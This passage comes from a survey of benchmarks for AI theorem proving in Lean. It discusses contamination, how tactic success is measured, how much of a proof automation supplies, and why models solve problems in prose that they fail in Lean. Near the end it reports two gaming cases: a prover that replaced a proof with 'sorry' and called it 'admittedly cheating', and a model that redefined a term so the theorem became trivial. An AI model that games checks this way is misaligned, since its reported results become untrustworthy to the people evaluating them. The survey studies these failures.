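Familiarity with Mathlib can explain TaoBench's main result, especially where the library already contains the theorem or something close to it. Leaked solutions to Tao's exercises would raise the scores on his versions, so they can't explain the result. TaoBench is therefore better evidence about prior exposure than about contamination.

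### Mutated competition problems

To build MiniF2F-ALF, Leang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write five variants of each of the 244 miniF2F test problems. Some variants simplify, generalize or rephrase the theorem, while others turn a step of its proof or a related lemma into a new theorem. The model also renamed variables and changed numbers. They kept the two variants of each problem that differed most from the original by an automatic measure of similarity, which gave 488 statements.

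The table shows the percentage of problems that three of the models solved with 32 attempts.

| Model | Original | Mutated | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8 | 85.0 | 4.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1 | 83.6 | 4.5 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1 | 83.2 | 2.9 |

These drops are hard to interpret because the mutated theorems are not equivalent to the originals. A generalization may be harder to prove than the original, and a changed number can make a theorem false. The last digit of 2²⁰¹⁰ is 4, for example, but the last digit of 2²⁰¹¹ is 8. If the model changes the exponent but not the answer, the mutated theorem is unprovable. The researchers compiled every statement and had Claude judge whether it was a well-formed theorem, but a false theorem can pass both checks.

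The pattern of failures makes it a serious worry that some mutated statements are false. Four models, two from the Pythagoras family and two from the Goedel family, all failed the same 22 of the 244 original problems (9.0%) and the same 68 of the 488 mutated ones (13.9%). At the original rate, they would have shared 44 failures on the mutated problems. The 24 extra failures are 4.9% of the mutated set, slightly more than the largest drop in the table. If 24 of the 68 statements are false, they could account for the whole drop in all three scores.

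Leang and colleagues argue that mutation makes strong models easier to tell apart because the models disagree on more problems. The number of problems on which some of the four models succeeded and others failed rose from 19 to 21, but the mutated set is twice as large, so the rate of disagreement fell from 7.8% to 4.3%. False statements would lower the rate, since every model fails them, and so would true statements that are too hard for all four. Proving or refuting the 68 statements would show which they are.

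The researchers had trained the Pythagoras models on about two million examples, largely made with the same kinds of mutation, and they suggest that this training made the models more robust. The smaller model's drop is consistent with this, but the larger model's drop was slightly bigger than that of Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which had no such training.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

A tester can avoid false variants by proving that each one is equivalent to the original. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) does this for all 488 miniF2F problems. Its test set, miniF2F-rw, has 5 to 15 rewrites of each problem, about 5,700 statements in all, with a Lean certificate of equivalence for every rewrite. Typical changes reorder the terms of a sum, rearrange an equation or use different notation.

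The researchers tested three provers that write proofs without reasoning first. All three scored lower, on average, on a randomly chosen rewrite of a problem than on the original. With 64 attempts at each test problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score fell from 66.8% to 64.8%.

Some rewrites, however, were much easier than the original. In a few cases the DeepSeek model failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewrite. When Olejniczak and colleagues split the 64 attempts evenly among eight versions of each test problem, the model scored 68.8%, higher than when all 64 used the original wording.

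The results suggest that models are sensitive to wording in general, and that rewording a problem can help or hurt. A model that only recited proofs of the original problems would not behave this way. This sensitivity also affects how to read pass@k, because a model that fails 64 times on one wording may be able to prove the same theorem under another.

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts reformulate 30 more advanced problems by hand, and then counted the problems that a model solved in only one of the two forms. This measures sensitivity well because chance alone should produce about as many cases in each direction. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in the original form and none only in the new one. For GPT-5.4 the counts were two and one.

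If the two forms were equally hard, a six-to-none split in either direction would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But this split was the most lopsided among the 14 systems Yuan and colleagues tested, so it is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

The new forms may also be harder. One original problem is to prove that all the weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle. The reformulation is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. Getting from one to the other also requires the fact that the smallest convex set consists of exactly those weighted averages.

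### Inequalities built from simpler ones

Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, started from 75 fairly easy inequalities, each with a proof in Lean, and altered each one in two ways. Suppose that the original, or seed, is a² + b² ≥ 2ab for positive a and b. The two variants could then be:

- Duplicated: (a² + b²)(c² + d²) ≥ (2ab)(2cd)
- Substituted: a + b ≥ 2√a√b

A person who can prove the seed needs only one more idea for either variant. The first follows from proving the inequality for each pair of letters and multiplying the results. The second follows from applying the seed to √a and √b.

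The table shows success rates with 32 attempts on the 25 seeds that use the AM-GM inequality (the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean) and on their variants.

| Model | Seed | Duplicated | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 48.1 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6 | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4 | 11.7 | 45.2 |
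| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0 | 58.6 | 52.5 |

The proofs help explain these drops. Most of the models called `nlinarith`, the automatic tactic for inequalities, with a few squares as hints, and rarely applied AM-GM or another named inequality. This often works on a seed. A duplicated problem has twice as many variables and contains products of higher degree, so the tactic has much more to search through, and the model has to divide the problem into parts first. Many of the successes on seeds therefore came from a habit that works on short inequalities but involves little argument the model could reuse. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose training involved splitting theorems into smaller goals, held up best.

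Longer proofs probably explain some of its remaining drop. On the problems it could solve at all, about 50% of its attempts at seeds succeeded, compared with about 25% of its attempts at variants. A model that had to prove two separate halves, each with a 50% chance of success, would also succeed 25% of the time. Goedel-Prover-SFT's fall from 48.6% to 0.4% seems too large for longer proofs to explain.

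Zhao and colleagues also put the full Lean proof of the seed in the prompt. They report that all the models still struggled, and conclude that the models are weak at combining known results. Their figures are more encouraging than that conclusion. The table compares the success rates of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general reasoning model, when given 128 attempts.

| Variants | Without the seed's proof | With the seed's proof |
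|---|---|---|
| AM-GM, duplicated | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| AM-GM, substituted | 26.1 | 44.0 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz, duplicated | 32.6 | 84.0 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz, substituted | 22.1 | 40.0 |
| Other, duplicated | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| Other, substituted | 29.4 | 60.0 |

The seed's proof helped a great deal in five of the six groups. In those groups, many earlier failures must have occurred because the model could prove the seed in Lean only sometimes or not at all. The duplicated AM-GM problems fit the researchers' conclusion much better, because the seed's proof did not help there.

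Zhao and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-SFT on about 8,000 proofs of altered problems, all derived from the AM-GM seeds. With 3,200 attempts, its score on the duplicated AM-GM problems rose from 4% to 56%. The model barely improved on substituted problems or on those derived from other seeds. So a model can learn to handle one kind of alteration without getting much better at combining results in general.

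### Which explanations remain

The table compares the five larger tests by asking whether each possible cause could explain the drop in scores.

| Test | Memory | Unfamiliar definitions | Greater difficulty | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated Natural Number Game | Yes | Only their names | No | Slightly, through extra tokens |
| TaoBench | Only of Mathlib | Yes | Yes, through missing lemmas | Yes |
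| MiniF2F-ALF | Yes | No | Yes, including false statements | Unlikely |
| miniF2F-rw | Yes | No | Slightly, if the model must undo the rewrite | Unlikely |
| Ineq-Comp | Yes, of the seeds | No | Yes, through longer proofs | Unlikely |

None of these tests isolates the effect of memory just by comparing scores on original and altered problems, because the alteration may also make the problems harder. A tester also needs a control group of problems that the model has never seen, altered in the same way. If the alteration adds difficulty, scores should fall on both groups, and any extra drop on the familiar problems is evidence of memory.

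MiniF2F-rw comes close to this because developers use the development half of miniF2F to choose among versions of a model, and sometimes to train it, but are supposed to leave the test half alone. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B fell 7.3 points on the development half, from 78.4% to 71.1%, and 2.0 points on the test half, from 61.7% to 59.7%. Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the difference to wording that the developers had used when selecting the model.

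The extra 5.3 points are the clearest sign of memory in any of these experiments, and they may understate its effect, because the test half has been public since 2021 and the model may have seen those problems too. But the difference shrank to 2.2 points with 64 attempts, and at eight attempts it was below two points for both of the other provers. Even the DeepSeek model kept most of its successes on the development half when the wording changed.

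## What a tactic success rate measures

Most of the scores so far are theorem success rates, the share of theorems for which a model writes a complete proof that the proof assistant accepts. Researchers can also score a model on single tactics, but these tactic success rates are easy to misread because the term has several meanings and some tactics complete far more of a proof than others.

### Four ways to score a tactic

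Suppose that a library contains this small theorem with a two-line proof:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : 3 ≤ x) : x = 0 ∨ 2 ≤ x := by
  right
  linarith
```

∨ means "or". `right` selects the second half of the claim to prove, and `linarith`, an automatic tactic for linear inequalities, derives 2 ≤ x from 3 ≤ x. A tester shows a model the opening goal and asks for the next tactic. The table shows the scores for five possible answers.

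| Answer | Matches the library | Lean accepts it | Brings the proof closer | Finishes the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `right` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `exact Or.inr (by linarith)` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `left` | No | Yes | No | No |
| `rw [or_comm]` | No | Yes | No | No |
| `linarith` | No | No | No | No |

The second answer puts both lines of the library proof into one, so a tester who only compares texts would mark a complete proof as wrong. Lean accepts `left`, but the remaining goal is x = 0, which is false when x is at least 3. `rw [or_comm]` swaps the two halves of the claim, which is harmless but makes no progress. The success rate of these five answers is 20% if the tester counts text matches, 80% if the tester counts accepted tactics, 40% for useful tactics and 20% for finished theorems.

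Counting matches is easy because the tester doesn't have to run Lean. Counting the tactics Lean accepts is a stricter test of syntax but a weak test of strategy. Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to testing general models on next-tactic prediction for this reason. They argue that it would mostly measure whether a model can write a valid tactic that applies to the goal, not whether the tactic leads to a proof.

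Progress is the hardest of the four to measure, because the tester would have to know the shortest proof from every goal. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof's network to estimate progress, using about 258,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, each labeled with how much of the proof remained. But the proofs that people or models write are often longer than necessary, so even a tactic in a finished proof may have contributed nothing. In a typical run, the software could shorten 59% of NanoProof's proofs with more than one tactic by deleting tactics and checking that the rest still worked.

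### From single tactics to whole proofs

If a proof takes 20 tactics and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that the whole proof succeeds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per tactic, it rises to about 82%. A modest gain in the tactic success rate can therefore produce a large gain in the theorem success rate.

Steps in real proofs are not independent, partly because some theorems are easier than others. Suppose that every proof takes 20 steps, and that a model gets every step right on half of the theorems and 80% of the steps right on the other half. Its average is still 90% per step, but it proves about 51% of the theorems, instead of the 12% it would prove if every step had an independent 90% chance of being right.

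Dependence between steps can also make a tactic success rate overstate how well a model writes whole proofs. In a test based on human proofs, the model receives each goal from the human proof, even if its previous step was wrong. When it writes its own proof, it has to continue from the goals it has created. If it uses `left` when only the right side of a disjunction can be proved, no later tactic can complete the proof.

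The calculation changes again if Lean rejects every wrong tactic immediately and the model can try another one at the same point. The table compares this with restarting the whole proof after each failure, assuming a 90% success rate per tactic and 20 tactics per proof.

| Tries allowed | Retrying each tactic | Restarting the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 82% | 23% |
| 3 | 98% | 32% |

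These figures are too optimistic, because Lean rejects only tactics that don't apply. Suppose 5% of the model's tactics produce an error and another 5% are accepted but lead to a dead end. Even with unlimited retries after errors, only 90 of every 95 accepted tactics avoid a dead end, so a 20-step proof succeeds about 34% of the time. To do better, the search has to return to an earlier goal and try a different tactic there, as tree search does.

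### What automatic tactics do

The calculation above treats every tactic as one step of similar size, but some tactics run long procedures of their own.

`simp` simplifies a goal by rewriting it with equations that library authors have marked for this purpose, such as x + 0 = x. It stops when no marked equation applies.

`linarith` assumes the claim is false and tries to derive a contradiction by adding inequalities, each multiplied by a suitable number. To prove 2 ≤ x from 3 ≤ x, it assumes x < 2 and adds the two inequalities, which gives x + 3 < x + 2. Finding the multipliers is a standard linear programming problem, so the model doesn't have to supply them.

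`nlinarith` extends this method to products. It multiplies pairs of inequalities together and adds the fact that squares in the problem are never negative. It then treats each product, such as ab or a², as a separate unknown and proceeds as `linarith` does. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of inequalities, so the tactic can become very slow on large problems.

`omega` handles linear arithmetic with whole numbers. It can prove that 2x = 2y + 1 has no solution in the integers, although x = y + ½ is a solution in the real numbers.

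`grind` combines several procedures, which the Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares to engines sharing a whiteboard. The tactic starts from the assumptions and the negation of the claim, groups terms known to be equal, and lets each engine add new facts until a contradiction appears. One engine, described in the Reference's *E‑matching*, looks for terms that fit a library theorem and adds the matching instance of that theorem. Others split the proof into cases or do arithmetic. According to Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics*, `grind` is not designed for problems in which the number of combinations explodes, such as large pigeonhole problems.

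These engines also have to choose which theorem to apply and where to split into cases. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, tried to predict the right case split from features of the problem. None of their four models did better than random guessing, because the features don't show whether a split will make the search unmanageably large. A limited lookahead that runs only after the ordinary tactic has failed worked better, proving five theorems on which `grind` had run out of time.

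In Isabelle, `auto` applies simplification and logical reasoning to all open goals and leaves whatever it cannot prove. Isabelle can therefore accept a call to `auto` that only rearranges the goals. Sledgehammer can do more than `auto` because it draws on the whole library and on external provers.

### Who proved the inequality?

The inequality a² + b² ≥ 2ab has the one-line Lean proof shown earlier, `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]`, with (a − b)² ≥ 0 as the hint. In outline, the tactic works as follows:

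1. It assumes the opposite of the claim, a² + b² < 2ab.
2. It expands the hint to a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0.
3. It treats a², b² and ab as unknowns u, v and w, so the two facts become u + v < 2w and u + v ≥ 2w.
4. It combines them into a contradiction and builds a formal proof for the kernel.

The model chose the tactic and supplied the central idea, the hint, and `nlinarith` did the rest.

But the model may also give this kind of hint whatever the inequality. Squares of differences help prove so many inequalities that a short script could add one for every pair of variables, without using anything else about the problem. For three variables, that takes only three hints. A tester could run such a script as a further baseline. If the script proves the same theorem, the model's success is little evidence that it chose the hint for this problem.

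Zheng and colleagues describe a related theorem from miniF2F: if a² + b² = 2, then ab ≤ 1. OpenAI's GPT-f proved it in Lean by calling `nlinarith` with three squares as hints, of which only (a − b)² is necessary. A search that used `nlinarith` without hints failed. So did a version of GPT-f trained for Metamath, which has no such tactics and would have required a very long proof. Since neither the model nor the tactic could prove the theorem alone, there is no natural way to assign each a percentage of the credit.

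### What automation proves without a language model

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well automation does by itself. Their baseline tries a fixed list of 17 Lean tactics on the theorem, then repeatedly on the goals that result. It tries four strong tactics first, including `linarith` and `nlinarith`. This search proved 44 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (18.0%), 23 of them with a single tactic. GPT-f proved 24.6% in one attempt, so the baseline achieved more than two thirds of GPT-f's score without any learning.

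Automation did much worse on PutnamBench. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that Sledgehammer alone proved 3 of the 640 Isabelle problems, while CoqHammer, its counterpart for Rocq, proved none of 412. A low score on PutnamBench could therefore be better evidence of a model's own contribution than a much higher score on miniF2F.

*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents LeanHammer, a counterpart of Sledgehammer for Lean, and tests it on 500 theorems from Mathlib. The table shows how much its results depend on the library facts it receives.

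| Facts given to LeanHammer | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9% |
| Selected by MePo, a method without machine learning | 27.5% |
| Selected by a small neural network | 33.3% |
| Taken from the human proof | 43.0% |

The neural network has 82 million parameters and writes no proofs, but it is based on a small language model. Therefore only the 27.5%, not the 33.3%, is a pure automation baseline.

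Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026), in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, report the largest test of this kind. They connected Lean to the external prover Vampire and ran it for up to ten seconds on each of 196,083 Mathlib theorems. It proved 96,289 (49%). Between them, the six tools they compared, including `grind`, proved 124,854 (64%).

These percentages are high partly because every tool received the names of the theorems used in the human proof. In LeanHammer's test, this information raised the success rate from 16.9% to 43.0%. Some targets may also have been easy because Mathlib already contained an equivalent theorem. Still, if a model proves half of the theorems in a random sample from Mathlib, much of what it adds to existing automation may be its choice of which facts to use.

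### Subtracting the baseline

To separate a model's contribution from that of automation, a tester should compare the results problem by problem. In the Isabelle test on PutnamBench, Draft, Sketch, and Prove solved four problems using GPT-4, and Sledgehammer alone solved three. The totals differ by one, but Sledgehammer alone did not solve two of the four problems.

The simplest method is to remove every problem that the baseline solves and score the model on the rest. By Zheng and colleagues' totals, GPT-f proved about 60 of the 244 miniF2F problems. Even if these included all 44 that the baseline proved, GPT-f also proved about 16 of the other 200, so its score on those is at least about 8%.

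This remainder still does not measure the model alone, because the proofs that count towards it can rely heavily on automation. In the proof of the theorem about ab ≤ 1, for example, `nlinarith` did all the algebra. Subtraction can also remove genuine reasoning, since a model may prove an inequality by a careful chain of small steps even when `grind` could have proved it in a second.

The remainder also depends on the baseline. A new release of `grind` can shrink a model's remainder although the model itself has not changed.

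A tester could instead forbid automatic tactics, but scores would probably be low. The Metamath version of GPT-f, which had no such tactics, proved only 1.3% of the problems, using the same method and about as much computation as the Lean version. Forbidding them also has the opposite fault, because the model must write out routine algebra that mathematicians would skip. A model trained on proofs full of `nlinarith` would also have little training in working without it.

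### Does the length of a proof mean anything?

If tactics differ so much in size, counting them is a poor way to measure how much reasoning a proof contains. Arkoudas and Batzoglou develop this point in a comparison of 33 tests of reasoning. They list the largest number of inference steps that any problem requires for several of the tests, but leave the entry for miniF2F blank.

They argue that the number depends on the proof system. One line of Lean can correspond to thousands of steps in Metamath, and they ask whether a call to `nlinarith` should count as one step or thousands. GPT-f's accepted proofs show part of this difference, averaging 2.5 tactics in Lean and 20.3 steps in Metamath, although the Metamath version proved only three or four very easy problems.

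Computer scientists face a similar difficulty in measuring the length of a computation. They solve it by counting steps on a simple standard machine, since any reasonable machine can simulate another without too much slowdown. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that proofs have no generally accepted equivalent. A tester could expand every tactic into basic logical steps, but some theorems with short proofs in one basic system need exponentially longer proofs in another.

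Even an agreed count of proof steps might not match how difficult people find a problem. A mathematician's two-step argument can expand into thousands of formal steps, most of them routine. A problem that requires a clever idea from a person may also have a short brute-force proof that a machine finds easily.

The natural reply is that choosing the right tactic and hint is itself reasoning, however much work the tactic then does. Putnam problem B1 from 1988 is a good example. For any integers a and b that are at least 2, the solver must find positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. GPT-4 proved this in Lean with nine tactics, one of which was:

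```lean
use a - 1, b - 1, 1
```

This line gives the values of x, y and z. The other eight tactics introduce the variables, split the claim into parts and check the arithmetic with `linarith` and `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities. Finding these values is the mathematical content of the problem. GPT-4 did that without help from a tactic, though it may have memorized them from a published solution. None of the methods that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried in Isabelle, including Sledgehammer, proved the theorem.

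The example supports the reply, but it also shows why counting tactics is misleading. A model that got the eight routine tactics right and missed the `use` line would have a tactic success rate of 89% without working out how to solve the problem. Arkoudas and Batzoglou are right that the number of steps doesn't measure depth. That doesn't mean Lean proofs contain little reasoning, but to measure it, a tester has to look at which choices the model made.

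### Filling gaps in human proofs

Filling a short gap in somebody else's proof is a task between choosing a single tactic and proving a whole theorem. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 4,937 such gaps from Lean proofs in the theory of machine learning. About 59% come from proofs about optimization methods such as gradient descent, and the rest from probability theory. A model gets no credit for a tactic that Lean accepts but that doesn't help complete the gap.

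The researchers' software records the goal before and after one or more lines of a human proof, then creates a small theorem that assumes the old goal and claims the new one. This reverses the original step, in which the new goal had to imply the old one. The direction doesn't matter for most rewriting steps, since the two goals are equivalent, but the reversal can make the theorem easier to prove than the original step.

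The paper's illustration is such a case. The human author's line simplifies a long inequality to 0 ≤ a‖x − y‖, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two points. The model has to prove the short inequality and may assume the long one. But it may also assume that a is positive, and distances are never negative, so it can prove the short inequality immediately, without the algebra in the original line.

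The table shows the percentage of gaps that four systems filled, along with the results for automatic tactics alone. `aesop` is a Lean tactic that searches for a proof by applying rules from a list and backtracking when they fail. The models are small and date from 2025.

| System | 1 attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| STP | 27.0 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no reasoning | 16.9 | 62.1 |
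| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 20.2 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 18.4 | 39.5 |
| `grind` alone | 13.9 | – |
| `simp` alone | 18.3 | – |
| `aesop` alone | 43.3 | – |
| Six automatic tactics combined | 48.7 | – |

The six tactics together filled far more gaps than any model on its first attempt. Even with 32 attempts, three of the eight models tested filled fewer than the tactics did. Yang and colleagues conclude that language models have more potential than these tactics but cost too much to run. Their conclusion is fair for the best models, but a user with one short gap to fill would have done better to try `aesop` first.

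Based on the totals alone, the gaps that STP fills and the tactics miss could make up between 14.5% and 51.3% of the test. The lower figure applies if STP fills every gap that the tactics fill, and the higher one if it fills every gap that they miss. Only a gap-by-gap comparison can determine the true figure.

Reasoning at length before writing the proof raised the score of DeepSeek's model slightly on the first attempt but lowered it by more than 22 points with 32 attempts. Yang and colleagues suspect that models trained for competitions overthink such short tasks. The pattern also suggests that attempts with reasoning were more alike, so additional attempts produced fewer new proofs.

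Some of the failures occurred because the models lacked knowledge of the library. On the 1,547 gaps that require a named theorem, putting the right theorems in the prompt raised the success rate of DeepSeek's model without reasoning from 58.4% to 71.9% with 32 attempts, and STP's from 57.7% to 61.9%. When the prompt instead contained 20 candidate theorems, most of them irrelevant, STP scored 56.0%, slightly below its score without help.

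FormalML also measures difficulty by proof length. With 128 attempts at each gap, STP filled 55.5% of those whose human proof had three lines, but only 33.4% of those with five. Length was a useful guide here, despite Arkoudas and Batzoglou's objection, because all the proofs were in Lean and came from two projects. It would be a much poorer guide to whether a five-line gap in Lean is harder than a ten-line gap in Isabelle.

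## Why models solve problems in prose that they fail in Lean

A model that cannot prove a theorem in Lean may still be able to prove it in prose. Several research groups have given models the same problems in both forms, and the models did far better in prose.

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares models' performance in prose and in Lean on abstract and commutative algebra. Its problems come in three levels: FATE-M (150 undergraduate textbook exercises), FATE-H (100 problems from honors exams or graduate courses) and FATE-X (100 problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam). Eight models wrote whole proofs in Lean, with 64 attempts per problem and no feedback. The best score was 62.7% on FATE-M and 3% on FATE-H, and no model solved any FATE-X problems.

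Most of the models worked out a proof in prose and then translated it into Lean, so the researchers could grade the prose and the Lean code separately. Experts in algebra read the prose from one attempt per problem and ignored the Lean code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | FATE-H, prose | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, prose | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
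| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimina-Prover | 35 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The prose scores are based on one attempt per problem and the Lean scores on 64, so the gap would be wider with equal numbers of attempts. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, given two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X problems they received. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well in prose but completed no proofs in Lean.

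Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is translating arguments into Lean. This fits FATE-H, where DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct argument in prose for 71 of the 100 problems. It fits FATE-X less well, because even perfect translation would have raised the model's score only to 33%.

Having to write Lean may also make a model's prose proofs worse. On FATE-X, 33% of DeepSeek-R1's prose proofs were correct when it also had to write Lean, and 43% when it saw only the prose problem and wrote only prose. With one attempt at each of 100 problems, chance could explain this difference.

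Newer models do better on FATE-H, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 29% on its first attempt in the daVinci-Prover tests with library search.

### Analysis, applied mathematics and category theory

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on mathematical analysis, which deals with limits, integrals and spaces of functions. Level I has 100 undergraduate exercises, and Level II has 100 problems from PhD qualifying exams. With eight attempts, GPT-5.5 had the best Lean score on Level I, at 16%, and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the best on Level II, at 5%.

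Three open models also each wrote one prose proof per problem, which GPT-5.5 graded. The table compares the percentage of correct prose proofs with the percentage of problems solved in Lean within 32 attempts.

| Model | Level I, prose | Level I, Lean | Level II, prose | Level II, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

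GLM-5.1 was the best of the three models in prose, but DeepSeek-V3.2 solved seven times as many Level I problems in Lean as GLM-5.1 did. A tester who saw only the Lean scores would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-V3.2 is better at finding proofs.

The setup also held the models back. Each attempt was a single answer of at most 32,000 tokens, without library search or error messages. GPT-5.5 solved all 672 PutnamBench problems in the h1 harness, where it could check and revise its work. Analysis problems may be harder to write in Lean, but this model can clearly score above 16% with better tools.

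*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 778 textbook exercises in optimization and numerical mathematics. Five general models scored between 70% and 83.8% in prose on their first attempt, as graded by a language model. In Lean, with 32 attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score at 19.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 11.7%. GPT-5.4 solved 44% when it worked as an agent, with up to 40 turns to search the library and test pieces of a proof. It used about 2 million tokens per exercise in that setup, compared with 0.26 to 0.7 million for models without it.

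The paper is inconsistent about what the agent setup added. One passage in its appendix describes the 32 attempts as independent, but others describe them as rounds of repair that used Lean's error messages and a search tool. If they were rounds of repair, the model already had feedback, so the agent setup's gain came from a better way of working and a larger budget.

Two specialized systems, M2F and Aristotle, had eight hours for each of 200 randomly chosen exercises. M2F solved 71.5% and Aristotle 62.5%. M2F's Lean score is within the range of the general models' prose scores, although those models had only one attempt and far less time.

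*LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 theorems from category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. It reports no prose scores, but one experiment helps explain the gap between prose and Lean. Gemini 3 Pro solved 8% of the theorems in four separate attempts, 12% in four rounds with Lean's error messages, and 20% when it could also search Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from not knowing what Mathlib contains or how to use it. The best model without an agent setup, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 12%, and the best agent, using GPT-5.2, solved 24%.

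The LeanCat paper also stresses that Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 55% on easy theorems to 0% on hard ones. But half of each theorem's difficulty rating came from how the five tested models did on it in the agent setup. Theorems were rated hard partly because these models failed them, so a steep drop was to be expected.

The gap between prose and Lean has already closed on PutnamBench. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of 114 PutnamBench problems in prose, as judged by human graders. The best non-agentic prover it cites, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of the benchmark in Lean. By August 2026, a system had solved every problem in Lean, so the gap of more than 60 points reflected the tools and training of 2025 rather than a lasting limit on what models could formalize.

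### Which failures would count against a mathematician

In FATE, Lean experts examined the FATE-H attempts in which the prose argument was correct but the Lean proof failed. Most of these attempts contained several kinds of error, and the table shows how many contained each kind.

| Error | DeepSeek-R1 (71 attempts) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (39 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused library theorems and definitions | 70 | 35 |
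| Misunderstood Lean's syntax, types or tactics | 70 | 36 |
| Gaps left open, repetition or unmatched brackets | 18 | 19 |
| Lean proof departed from the prose argument | 0 | 3 |

A proof can fail in Lean because the model gets the name of a library lemma wrong, a mistake that usually wouldn't count against a mathematician writing in prose. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for example, needed the standard fact that the kernel of a group homomorphism is a normal subgroup, but it guessed the name wrong, citing it as `MonoidHom.ker_normal`.

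An invented theorem is more serious if it replaces the proof. One FATE-X problem is to show that every nontrivial element of a certain infinite group has infinitely many conjugates. DeepSeek-R1's prose proof stated that the group's center is trivial and cited this as a known theorem. According to the graders, this is equivalent to the problem, so the model had proved nothing. When Lean reports an unknown name, a tester who cares about the mathematics has to check whether the theorem it refers to is true and whether that theorem is easier to prove than the problem.

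Type errors are mostly harmless by a mathematician's standards. One Level I problem in MA-ProofBench is to prove that the integral of |f| over a set E is smaller than any chosen ε if the measure of E is small enough. In Lean, this integral is a real number, but the measure of E belongs to a different type, which includes infinity. Pu and colleagues found that confusing these two types was the most common type error. People move between them without comment, and a grader would object only if an infinite value made a step wrong, as when a proof subtracts infinity from infinity.

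Incomplete proofs are harder to judge because a count of them doesn't separate skipped algebra from a missing main step. In a sample of failures on Level II, Pu and colleagues counted 80 incomplete proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some proofs of this kind are incomplete because the model called `linarith` on an inequality that isn't linear, and a mathematician might skip the same algebra. Others leave out the main step. In FATE, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 once replaced an entire proof with `sorry` and wrote that this was "admittedly cheating".

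Long and colleagues also classified failures, and their figures suggest which kinds remain once a system has better tools. An attempt could have more than one label, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of failure | General models, 32 attempts | M2F | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misused library results | 72.6% | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| Types and other details of representation | 50.8% | 45.6% | 38.7% |
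| Breaking the proof into steps and completing them | 71.5% | 68.4% | 69.3% |

Library errors are much less common than before in the failures of M2F and Aristotle, but planning problems are about as common. Planning is closer to what mathematicians mean by skill than knowing the library is. Still, some of these plans failed because Mathlib lacks elementary results that a textbook reader could cite, so the system had to prove a long chain of them first.

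In *TheoremBench*, Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026) gave provers classical theorems either alone or with the supporting lemmas as assumptions. With the lemmas, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's success rate rose from 5.3% to 26.3% in 64 attempts. The lemmas supplied missing library results but also revealed ideas from the human proof, so the gain reflects both.

Some Lean proofs fail because their mathematics is wrong, which would be a fault in prose too. In one LeanCat problem, the model had to show that something exists and chose an empty category as its example, which reduced the goal to a false statement. In FATE, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gave a correct prose argument that sin 1° is algebraic, meaning it is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. But its Lean proof relied on the false claim that the real numbers have finite dimension over the rationals.

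A model can also change the question. In another LeanCat problem, the model redefined a term in the theorem so that the claim became trivial, and Lean accepted the proof. Xu and colleagues describe these failures but don't count them, so their paper doesn't show how common mathematical mistakes were compared with errors in Lean.

### Errors in grading prose

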